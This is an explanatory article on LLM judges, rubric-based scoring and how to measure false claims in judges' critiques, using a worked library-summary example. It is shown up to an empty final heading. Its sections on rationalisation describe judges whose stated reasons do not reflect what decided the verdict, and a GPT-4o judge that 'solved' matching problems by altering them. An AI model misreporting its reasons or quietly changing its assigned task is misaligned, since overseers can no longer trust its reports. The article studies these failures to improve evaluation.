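# Rubric-based critiques from LLM judges, and whether scoring each dimension reduces hallucination

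## What LLM judges, critiques and rubrics are

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that evaluates the output of another system. That output may be a summary, an essay or an answer to a medical question. The judge returns a verdict, usually a score, often with a critique, which is a written account of what is right and wrong in the output.

Developers turned to LLM judges because human experts are slow and expensive, and cheap automatic metrics can miss factual errors. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, but a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a fact backwards. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. It found that GPT-4 agreed with people's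 preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The practice has since spread widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used it in medicine alone.

Zheng and colleagues counted explanations among the main advantages of an LLM judge, since it gives reasons along with its score. The 80% figure doesn't show whether those reasons are true, because it comes from comparing only verdicts.

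### What a judge takes in and returns

The general definition in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* by Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) is loose: a model receives something to evaluate together with a context, normally a prompt, and generates an evaluation, which "could be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence". A tighter version comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. In slightly simplified notation, a judge J computes

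J(I, C) = (e, z)

where C is the output under judgment and I is the instruction. The instruction contains the request that the output was meant to answer, the form the verdict should take, and optional extras such as a reference answer or a set of criteria. On the right-hand side, z is the verdict and e is the explanation, which is also optional.

This definition doesn't require the score z to depend on the critique e. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so a score written before the critique cannot depend on the critique. Some prompts therefore require the critique first. The prompt for *Prometheus* (2023), a model trained to grade other models' answers, requires detailed feedback followed by a whole number from 1 to 5. With this order the feedback can influence the score, though it isn't guaranteed to.

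An LLM judge can score one output by itself (pointwise), pick the better of two or declare a tie (pairwise), or rank a longer set (listwise). Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between scoring and comparing. A judge that scores answers singly may miss subtle differences between them, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparisons are less prone to such shifts, but their number grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225.

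Comparison also introduces its own error, because the verdict can depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Both models date from 2023, and the answers were deliberately hard to tell apart. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

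Critiques from pointwise judging, which assesses one output at a time, are easier to check than critiques that compare two answers. A reader can check a claim such as "the date is wrong" against the source, but there is more room for argument about whether one answer is "more detailed" than another.

### Free-form judging, and an example

In free-form judging, the judge receives the task and the output but no stated criteria, and gives a verdict and an explanation. Chen and colleagues call this "vanilla" prompting in their long-form benchmark and describe it as the most common setting.

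An invented example shows what can go wrong. The source is a short notice about a library:

> The library opened in 1962. It lends 40,000 books a year and closes on Mondays. A roof repair costing £120,000 ended in March.

Another system has produced this summary:

> The library opened in 1962, lends 40,000 books a year and is open daily. Its roof repair cost £120,000.

The summary has two faults. "Open daily" contradicts the source, and the month in which the repair ended is missing. Now suppose that a judge, asked only for its opinion, writes the following:

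> The summary reports the lending figure correctly, but it gives the wrong opening year and leaves out the cost of the roof repair. It also wrongly describes the library as open daily.

Two of this critique's four claims are true, because the lending figure is right and "open daily" is wrong. The other two are false, because the year in the summary matches the source and the last sentence does include the cost. The critique also doesn't mention the missing month.

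Suppose the judge also gives a score of 3 out of 5, and a careful human reader who found the two real faults gives the same score. The judge would be perfect if measured by agreement on scores, even though half of what it wrote is false. An editor who followed its advice would change a date that was right.

### Rubrics, dimensions, checklist items and anchors

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with descriptions of what earns each score. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric's criteria should be explicit, organised, separable from one another, and independently checkable.

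Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall score. An analytic rubric scores dimensions such as accuracy or completeness separately. An atomic rubric is a checklist of narrow yes-or-no questions. The choice of dimensions depends on the task. In the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the recurring dimensions included factuality, completeness, presentation and safety, as well as some that wouldn't suit a library notice, such as empathy.

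Even a single quality can be scored in several ways. To judge whether a medical chatbot had left out anything important, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm to the patient, and a checklist specific to each question.

A score anchor defines a score by describing what an output must show to earn it. The *Prometheus* prompt contains one criterion and five anchors, one for each score from 1 to 5. In *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric-based judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also recommend short scales with clear anchors. They note that without these, a model's scores can cluster on one value, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

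A rubric for the library summary could look like this:

| Dimension | Checklist items | Anchor for 1 | Anchor for 2 | Anchor for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Where the summary gives the opening year, lending figure, opening days, repair cost or month of completion, does each match the source? | Two or more details contradict the source | One detail contradicts the source | No detail contradicts the source |
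| Completeness | Does the summary mention the opening year? The lending figure? The opening days? The repair cost? The month the repair ended? | Two or more details are missing | One detail is missing | No detail is missing |
| Clarity | Can a reader who has not seen the source follow each sentence at first reading? | Two or more sentences need rereading | One sentence needs rereading | No sentence needs rereading |

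The summary gives the wrong opening days, which a judge could count under accuracy, completeness or both. In this rubric, a detail that is present but wrong lowers only the accuracy score, so that one error does not lower two scores. The correct scores are therefore 2 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 3 for clarity.

The usual way to get a single score is a weighted average. Rao and Callison-Burch give each level a value between 0 and 1, multiply it by the weight of its criterion and divide the sum by the total weight (criteria with negative weights, which subtract penalties, need a little more care). If the three levels here are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the weights are 3 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 1 for clarity, the summary scores (1.5 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.58. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show which dimension lowered it.

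The evidence is mixed on whether judges reach better verdicts with a rubric. In the long-form benchmark of Chen, Dong and colleagues, where outputs average more than 9,000 tokens (word fragments), a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with experts on a set of Chinese research reports from 38% to 69%. But when GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by the quality of their content, the rubric lowered agreement from 33% to 20%. These figures, too, compare verdicts and don't measure whether the critiques are true.

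There is no obvious reason why a rubric must make a critique true. A judge with the table above in its prompt can still wrongly claim, under accuracy, that the summary gives the wrong opening year, and score it 1 instead of the 2 it deserves. The heading and score may even make the false claim more convincing.

### Three failures called hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers several different failures in writing about judges, and a remedy for one of them need not touch the others.

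A critique hallucination is a false statement in the critique about the output, its source or the task, such as "The opening year is wrong" when the year is correct. Li and colleagues describe judges that misdescribe answers, invent flaws or alter the task. In one case they report, a prototype judge built on GPT-4o was given matching problems from a clinical trial design benchmark to evaluate, and it "solved" them by changing them.

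A rationalisation is an explanation that sounds plausible but does not reflect what determined the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, define it in causal terms: the explanation persuades, yet it cites features that were not responsible for the decision. Nobody can observe directly everything that went into a decision, so they propose a substitute test. Keep the texts X fixed and change only a cue C that carries no evidence about quality, for instance a label for who wrote each summary. A sound judge should then satisfy

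Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

where r is its ranking, and its explanations should stay stable as well. If the ranking follows the label while the explanation talks of clarity and coverage, the explanation is a rationalisation. Zheng and colleagues had already printed a small instance. GPT-4 preferred one chatbot's answer as the more detailed when that answer came first, and preferred the rival's when the order changed. Position seems to have decided the matter, and detail supplied the reason.

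A critique can be a rationalisation without containing any false statements. A judge swayed by a label could praise the library summary for its correct lending figure and opening year, even though neither affected the score. A false statement can also be the real reason for a score, as when a judge misreads 1962 as 1926 and marks the summary down for it. Checking the critique against the source would catch the misreading but not the rationalisation.

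Agreement on a verdict also reveals little about the reasons behind it. DeLucia and colleagues examined cases where a judge and a clinician both called a chatbot's answer incomplete. The judge identified the clinician's core concern in only 24.6% of them, and in 30.2% the two cited entirely different omissions. In an answer about weightlifting in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights dropping on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. This is weaker evidence about whether judges act on their stated reasons than a test with altered labels, since the judge may have acted on its stated reason even though the clinician had a different one. The study also relied on another language model, GPT-5 Mini, to do the matching. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose toolkit requires an explanation for every verdict, warn that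 such explanations are post-hoc rationalisations and do not replace human review.

The remaining failure is in detection, when a judge misses a hallucination in the text it is judging, such as "Open daily", which came from the system that wrote the summary. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) measured this skill on news summaries in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the existing human labels in 86 to 89% of cases. On one dataset, only 18.4% of the summaries contained a hallucination, so a judge that always answered "none" would have scored nearly 82%. On the other, about half did, so the models' scores of 86 to 88% there are much stronger evidence that they can detect hallucinations. The scores rose when two people reviewed the disputed cases, but both were co-authors of the study and could see the models' reasons as they decided.

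LLM judges appear to find finer distinctions harder. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) corrupted correct answers step by step. In one series, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 1776 to August 1776 and then to 1781, and by the last version Spain has replaced Britain as the colonial ruler. LLM judges tracked the decline less well than methods that break an answer into separate claims and check each one. The paper also cites FBI, a 2024 benchmark in which judges missed, on average, more than half of the deliberate drops in quality.

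The literature often doesn't separate these failures. Li and colleagues, for example, discuss invented flaws and missed hallucinations in a single paragraph under the heading "Evaluation hallucination". But a judge can miss a hallucination without writing anything false, simply by not mentioning "open daily". If it instead writes "every detail matches the source", that statement is false and counts as a critique hallucination. Other misses are failures of detection skill and fall outside the subject here, which is false statements in critiques and explanations that do not reflect the verdict.

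### The question about rubrics

"Rubric-based judging" covers several practices. The prompt names the criteria, and the judge scores each dimension separately. Stricter versions also require the judge to quote evidence from the text, sometimes before it gives any score, which is called evidence locking. Developers may also calibrate the judge by using human-rated examples to fit a mapping from its scores to human scores.

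These practices could affect the false claim about the opening year in different ways. Naming accuracy as a criterion might prompt the judge to recheck the source, or might merely give it a heading under which to find fault. Scoring accuracy separately might keep a poor overall impression of the summary from turning into a specific complaint about the date. Requiring quotations would put "opened in 1962" from the source next to the same words from the summary, which makes the claim hard to sustain. Calibration could move the accuracy score from 1 to 2, but would not remove the false sentence.

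The question is which part of rubric-based judging, if any, reduces the number of false claims in a critique when the judge model and the text being judged stay the same. The count has to allow for length, since a longer critique has more room for errors.

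## How critiques hallucinate and how to count it

A judge can be wrong about the output, the source or the task, and a reader has to check a different text to catch each kind of mistake. In the library critique, the complaint that the summary leaves out the cost of the roof repair misdescribes the output, and rereading the summary is enough to refute it. The complaint about the opening year is an invented flaw, and refuting it requires checking the source. The judge could also have altered the task, for instance by marking the summary down as unsuitable for children when nobody had asked for a children's version. A reader would catch that by checking the instructions.

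These kinds overlap. A judge that misreads the summary's 1962 as 1926 has misdescribed the output, and will probably then criticize the date as wrong. Anyone who counts the kinds separately needs a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to classify the claim by its earliest mistake.

### The evidence in the healthcare review

The list of three kinds of critique hallucination comes from a single sentence in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, and the passage around it cites two primary studies. Curran, Neehal and colleagues (2024) is the source for the GPT-4o prototype that changed its matching problems. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested judges on summaries of patient records and found them unreliable at spotting factual hallucinations, but this isn't evidence that the judges hallucinate in their own critiques. The review therefore documents one case of an altered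 task. It gives no example of a misdescribed answer or an invented flaw, and no rate for any of the three.

Curran and colleagues probably used *CTBench* (2024), whose design shows how a judge could alter a task without anyone noticing. A model proposes baseline features for a clinical trial, which are patient characteristics that researchers record at the start, such as age. GPT-4o then compares this list with the real trial's and pairs features that mean the same thing, using each only once. It returns the pairs and the unmatched features from each list. If it rewords a feature to make it fit, or adds one, the result still looks valid, but the score is for a different set of features. A short program could catch this by checking that every feature in the result comes from the input and is used only once.

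Hallucination rates for critiques are scarce, partly because few people have looked for them. Li and colleagues sort the measures used to validate LLM judges in medicine into nine categories, including correlation with expert scores, classification accuracy and cost. None of the nine counts false statements in what the judge writes. Thirteen of the studies do report how often judges agreed with experts, and the median rate was 83%.

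A badly written prompt can also make a judge report flaws that don't exist. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which deals with clinical notes, argues that a judge will flag legitimate medical inferences as hallucinations if its prompt counts every claim without direct support in the source as one. For example, a doctor might write "hypertension" after a patient reports a series of high readings without using the word. A judge following that prompt would wrongly flag the note because the word is missing from the conversation. A stricter rubric could therefore increase the number of falsely reported hallucinations.

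### Objections that are true but trivial

Some objections are accurate but useless. DeLucia and colleagues looked at cases where a judge called a medical chatbot's answer incomplete and the clinician did not. In 50 to 81% of these cases, depending on the rubric, the clinician considered the missing material supplementary. The share was highest for the question-specific checklist. In such a case, "The answer does not mention X" may well be true, but the judge gives X too much importance. A count of false statements would not include this mistake, yet a system that rewrote answers on the judge's advice would add material that patients don't need.

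The opposite error was also common. When the clinician found an omission and the judge passed the answer, the explanation gave no sign that the judge had detected the omission in 49 to 77% of cases.

The same study compared the judge's and clinician's reasons when both gave a verdict of "incomplete". They fully shared the core concern in only about a quarter of these cases and partly overlapped in another 45.2%. This comparison doesn't penalise overflagging, because it checks only whether the judge raised the clinician's concern. A judge that raised it along with ten spurious ones would count as fully aligned. The figures therefore measure the concerns judges miss and are little help in estimating how many they make up.

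### OpenAI's code critics and the cost of length

The best-known early attempt to have people rate invented flaws comes from OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. It belonged to the GPT-4 family and is long out of date, but the evaluation is still instructive. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it

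- caught the inserted bug
- covered all the clear and severe problems
- contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks
- was helpful overall.

Models caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each task. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. Longer critiques tended to score better on catching bugs and on coverage, but were also more likely to contain hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. CriticGPT still invented problems even though it attached each comment to a quotation from the code.

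OpenAI managed the trade-off with a search procedure. For each piece of code it sampled 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

where the reward score came from a model trained to predict contractors' ratings. A larger modifier favours longer critiques. People helped as well: contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments, and these teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone while hallucinating less.

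A longer critique is more likely to contain at least one false claim simply because it makes more claims. Suppose one claim in five is false, whatever the critique's length, and errors occur independently. A critique with three claims then has a 49% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with ten has an 89% chance. The finding about length therefore can't show whether individual claims became less reliable, because it rests on ratings of whole critiques. Grouping hallucinated bugs with nitpicks also mixes false complaints with petty ones.

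More recent judges face a similar trade-off. DeLucia and colleagues gave some judges worked examples, reasoning steps and an explicit instruction to search for missing information. On a set of answers annotated by clinicians, these additions raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 Mini caught with the three-point scale from 52% to 82%. The share of its "incomplete" verdicts that were correct barely changed, from 39% to 38%. Since 34% of the answers were incomplete, flagging answers at random would have done nearly as well on that measure. With the checklist, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer, but only 34% of its "incomplete" verdicts were correct, which means it flagged practically every answer. These figures measure verdicts, and counting individual claims requires a finer method.

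### Counting claims

That method comes from *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which applies precision and recall, two standard measures in search and classification, to the separate statements in a critique. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the real points that it finds. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a reference answer to the original request, and a reference critique that contains everything a good critic should say about the output.
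2. Split the critique under test into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
3. Check each claim against the request, the output and the reference answer, and mark it true or false with a reason.
4. Split the reference critique in the same way, and check whether the critique under test states or implies each of its points.
5. Compute the scores.

The formulas are

precision = true claims / all claims in the critique

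recall = reference points found / all reference points

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a summary, the source text does most of the work of the reference answer. The library critique contains four claims:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The summary reports the lending figure correctly | Source and summary both have 40,000 | True |
| It gives the wrong opening year | Source and summary both have 1962 | False |
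| It leaves out the cost of the repair | The summary has £120,000 | False |
| It wrongly describes the library as open daily | The source has it closing on Mondays | True |

Precision is 2/4, or 0.5. The reference critique makes two points, that "open daily" is wrong and that the month the repair ended is missing. The judge found only the first, so recall is 1/2, or 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5.

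F1 is useful for ranking critiques, but it doesn't distinguish false claims from missed points. A critique that makes no false claims and finds one point in three also has an F1 of 0.5, and an editor would much prefer it to the library critique. A study of hallucination should therefore report precision and recall separately.

A judge can also raise its precision by making safe remarks. The library critique gets credit for its true statement about the lending figure, even though that statement doesn't call for any change. Only one of the three claims that allege a fault is true, so precision on faults is 0.33. Precision also depends on how the splitter divides the critique into claims. If the splitter turns "it wrongly describes the library as open daily" into two claims, that the summary describes the library as open daily and that this is wrong, then three of the five claims are true and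 overall precision rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Comparing two prompts' scores therefore requires the same splitting rules for both.

Longer critiques can contain more false claims even when their precision, the share of claims that are true, is the same. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, critiques by language models contained 8.1 claims on average, while critiques by people contained 3.3. If 80% of the claims were true in both groups, model critiques would average about 1.6 false claims and human critiques about 0.7. We need both precision and the number of false claims per critique to tell whether a rubric made a judge more accurate or just made it write less.

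### Planting a known error

Writing a full reference critique is laborious, and a tester who puts the error there can skip much of the work. The contractors at OpenAI did this by hand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, automated it for judges that choose the better of two answers. They took questions with known answers from medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a flawed version with one planted error: a fabricated fact, a reversed piece of logic, an overclaim or an omission. A separate GPT-4o call rated how subtle the error was, and the flawed answer went back for up to three rewrites if the error was too obvious. The result was 2,092 pairs. (The benchmark also has versions that vary style, length and order.)

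Seven judges then gave a verdict and a brief reason for each pair. Since the tester knows what is wrong with the flawed answer, they can find verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read reasons given for correct verdicts and decided whether they identified the relevant error or merely restated the verdict. The results below come from 245 hard pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong.

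| Judge | Correct verdicts with a supporting reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 75–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 57–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 50–100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 25–100% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 33–100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.2% | 23–77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 11–78% |

Taken at face value, more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct verdicts had reasons that missed the point. But the intervals are far too wide to rank the judges, and Li, Liu and colleagues call this measure exploratory. The samples seem to have been very small, since six reasons out of seven would give 85.7% with an interval from 57 to 100. Still, the results make it plausible that correct verdicts with wrong reasons are common on hard material, at least for some judges.

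The percentages also don't measure how often each judge chose the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 75%, but it chose the correct answer so rarely that it was right with a supporting reason in only 20.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right with a supporting reason in 76.9%.

To catch an omission, a critic has to notice something that isn't on the page. On another set of 139 hard pairs, built without reference to the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 76.3%. But it scored only 36.7% on the pairs where the planted error was an omission, below the 50% expected from guessing. There were only 30 such pairs, but the result suggests that a judge could be good at catching errors like "open daily" and still overlook omissions like the missing month.

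This kind of test mostly measures recall, because a reason that names the planted error and adds two imaginary ones can still pass. To measure how often the judge invents faults, a tester would also have to include outputs known to be sound, so that any fault it reports is false. For the library notice, the tester would run the judge once on a summary with a planted 1926, to see whether it finds the error, and once on a correct summary, to count the faults it reports.

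Scores also depend on which model plants the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers instead of GPT-4o, the judges' scores fell by up to 40 points, although the errors had the same subtlety rating. Comparing two prompts on the same set of planted errors avoids this problem, which arises when scores from different sets are compared.

### When the checker is wrong

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often give the work to another language model, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the judge. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 label claims as true or false, and its labels matched those of postgraduate students on 89% of claims in human critiques and 88% of claims in model critiques. Another student who labeled a sample did about as well. Without a reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 86% and 81%. The open models of the time ranged from 27% to 80%.

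But a checker that accepts nearly everything can still have high overall accuracy. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong measured performance on correct and incorrect feedback separately. Fourteen language models evaluated feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect or hallucinated feedback.

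A little algebra shows what such a checker does to a precision score. Let p be the true precision, a the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and b the share of false claims that it rejects. The measured precision q is

q = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

With a = 0.96 and b = 0.25, if half of a critique's claims are false, its measured precision is 0.86. If a better prompt raised the true precision from 0.5 to 0.8, the measured value would rise only from 0.86 to 0.92. A study that relied on this checker could easily miss the improvement and conclude that rubrics make no difference.

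If people check a sample of the same claims, they can estimate a and b and work backwards:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The correction is less reliable when the checker is less accurate. Here the denominator is 0.21, so any error in q becomes almost five times as large in p. When a and b add up to 1, the checker accepts true and false claims at the same rate, and no correction can recover p.

The evaluator in the planted-error study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, erred in the other direction. On 120 reasons that a person also labelled, it never accepted one the person rejected, but it rejected 12.8% of those the person accepted, mainly where the planted error was an omission. The shares in the table are therefore probably somewhat low. Only one annotator labelled the reasons for this check, and that person could see the model's labels.

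Taking a vote among several checker models helps only if they make different mistakes, because a vote won't catch a false claim that they all accept. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, and the paper attributes this to a pattern that the models share and the people don't.

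### When the reference is incomplete

Recall has a different weakness because it counts only the problems listed in the reference critique. If the library reference had not mentioned the missing month, the judge's recall would have been 1/1 instead of 1/2, and its F1 0.67 instead of 0.5. A judge that noticed the missing month would have received no credit for it in recall. Precision doesn't have this problem because the checker tests each claim against the source and the summary.

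Sun and colleagues used reference critiques written by GPT-4. Two students rated them 6.56 out of 7 on average, which is better evidence that their content is sound than that they are complete, because a reader can overlook the same omission as the writer. The risk grows where few people can see the flaw, as with cultural errors that only locals notice. It also affects DeLucia and colleagues, who treat the clinician's notes as the standard. In roughly 80% of the cases where only the judge called an answer incomplete, its concerns were unrelated to anything in those notes. Most of those concerns were probably unimportant, but the clinician may have missed some that mattered.

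One remedy is for the tester to add any true and important point that a critique makes but the reference lacks, then score all the critiques again. This takes extra work, and the tester must do it for every prompt under comparison, or the longest critiques will set the standard for the rest.

### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement with human scores is the easiest check and the most commonly reported, but it doesn't test the critique itself, as the library example showed. Agreement also depends on which humans the judge is compared with. Li and colleagues mention a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. It can also depend on how many errors the material contains. In another study they reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on the original medical concepts, with a kappa of 0.78 (kappa corrects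 for chance, and 1 is perfect). When the researchers altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24.

A critique that supports its own verdict isn't necessarily true either. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, includes a test in which people read a judge's explanation and inferred which verdict it supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that same verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. These explanations also covered less of what human annotators had written than explanations for correct verdicts did. A reader who checks only whether the explanation supports the verdict will therefore miss most of the judge's errors.

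## Writing the rubric

The rubric for the library summary has three dimensions, a few narrow questions, and anchors based on the number of mistakes. Each of these choices affects what a judge can write.

### Choosing the dimensions

Dimensions should come from the task. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote rubrics from the user's request alone, before seeing any answers, so that nobody could tailor a criterion to an answer they liked. They also included requirements the user hadn't spelled out. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. Two annotators worked separately on each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics had four to six criteria.

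Weights also depend on the task. The library rubric weights every detail equally, so a summary that wrongly says the library is open on Mondays loses as many points as one that gets the roof bill wrong. If the readers are planning a visit, the opening days deserve more weight. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates rubrics, uses weights of 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.

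### Making the items narrow

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) is a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, most of which have their own rubrics. It required each criterion to test one thing and to be usable without a reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" meets the second requirement, but it wouldn't without "as 12 meters", because the judge would have to work out the length itself.

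A vague criterion for the library summary might be "The summary gives the right details about the library." A judge would have to decide which details matter, look each one up and keep track of the results. Here is the same criterion as checkable items:

| Detail | Is it there? | Is it wrong? | Answers for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | Does the summary say when the library opened? | Does it give a year other than 1962? | Yes, no |
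| Lending | Does it say how many books the library lends? | Does it give a figure other than 40,000 a year? | Yes, no |
| Opening days | Does it say when the library is open? | Does it say or imply that the library opens on Mondays? | Yes, yes |
| Repair cost | Does it give the cost? | Does it give a figure other than £120,000? | Yes, no |
| End of repair | Does it say when the repair ended? | Does it give a month other than March? | No, no |

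The answers pick out the wrong opening days and the missing month, so the summary's scores don't change.

The third column uses the question "Does it give a year other than 1962?" because this has a clear answer even when the summary gives no year. Judges can misapply a conditional question such as "If the summary gives an opening year, is it 1962?", though that wording may seem more natural. Tkachenko and colleagues describe a criterion for a medical answer that applied only if the answer mentioned whether a drug was on an essential medicines list. The judge failed an answer that never mentioned the list.

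These items should also make it harder to invent a flaw. A judge that has just answered "no" when asked whether the opening year is wrong can't then call it wrong without contradicting itself. But the rubric's facts have to be right. If its author entered 1926 by mistake, every judge that used the rubric would report an error that isn't there.

Narrow items also miss faults that nobody expected. If the summary placed the library in Leeds, none of the ten questions would catch it. A rubric therefore needs at least one open item, such as "Does the summary say anything that the notice does not support?", with a note that reasonable inferences are allowed.

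### Yes/no items, graded items and anchors

RubricBench and Rubricon both use yes/no criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist may miss small differences in quality in tasks like creative writing. In *GIM*, a judge can give partial credit on each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the scoring formula multiplies this by the judge's stated confidence. Oddly, this means a correct answer gets a lower score when the judge is unsure.

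Clarity is hard to split into yes/no facts, so the library rubric grades it on a scale. Each anchor on the scale should describe something another reader could look for. "Two or more sentences need rereading" does this, while "poor clarity" only restates the score.

People can disagree even about narrow criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts apply 367 criteria that experts had already applied to the same answers, and the two groups agreed 64% of the time. GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time. One precaution is to try a draft rubric on several judge models, as Patel and colleagues did, and rewrite any criterion that repeatedly gets low confidence.

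### One rubric for the task, or one for each prompt

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four levels of rubric detail on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The judges had no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared across similar questions, or criteria specific to each question. They preferred a physician's answer to a deliberately bad one most often when they had the question-specific criteria. With broad criteria, both answers tended to pass, which produced many ties.

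This test makes specific rubrics look better than they are, though. Dhole produced the bad answers by telling a model to follow rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so those answers were likely to fail the rubric for the question being asked.

Specific rubrics also take a lot of work to write. Each *GIM* problem took about 11 hours, including writing and reviewing the problem itself. For an organisation that summarises thousands of notices, a sensible compromise is to fix the dimensions and anchors once and write only the factual items for each notice.

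### Can a model write the rubric?

A language model can draft those items in seconds. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) used a framework called GER-Eval to test whether models can apply rubrics they write themselves. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote criteria for dialogue, chatbot answers, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then scored the same outputs twice, once with only the rubric and once with the rubric and some scored examples.

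Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own rubrics consistently and interpret them better than human ones. Their figures give this only limited support. The correlation between two rounds of scoring exceeded 0.8 in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The average over all 20 was 0.71 with the models' own rubrics and 0.76 with human rubrics.

Models agreed least when scoring factual material. When several models applied Llama's dialogue rubric, their agreement on each criterion was between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Llama's rubric for biomedical summaries, it was between −0.02 and 0.19. Agreement on accuracy, the criterion that matters most for hallucination, was only 0.07.

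RubricBench compares human-written and model-generated rubrics more directly. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers that were likely to mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. Each judge chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated, and with a human-written one.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
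|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written rubrics beat generated ones by 22 to 28 points. The gap was nearly as wide for the strongest judges in this table as for the weakest, though newer models have since appeared. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per question.

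The rubrics seem to cause more of the errors than the judges do. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini.

### Attempts to close the gap

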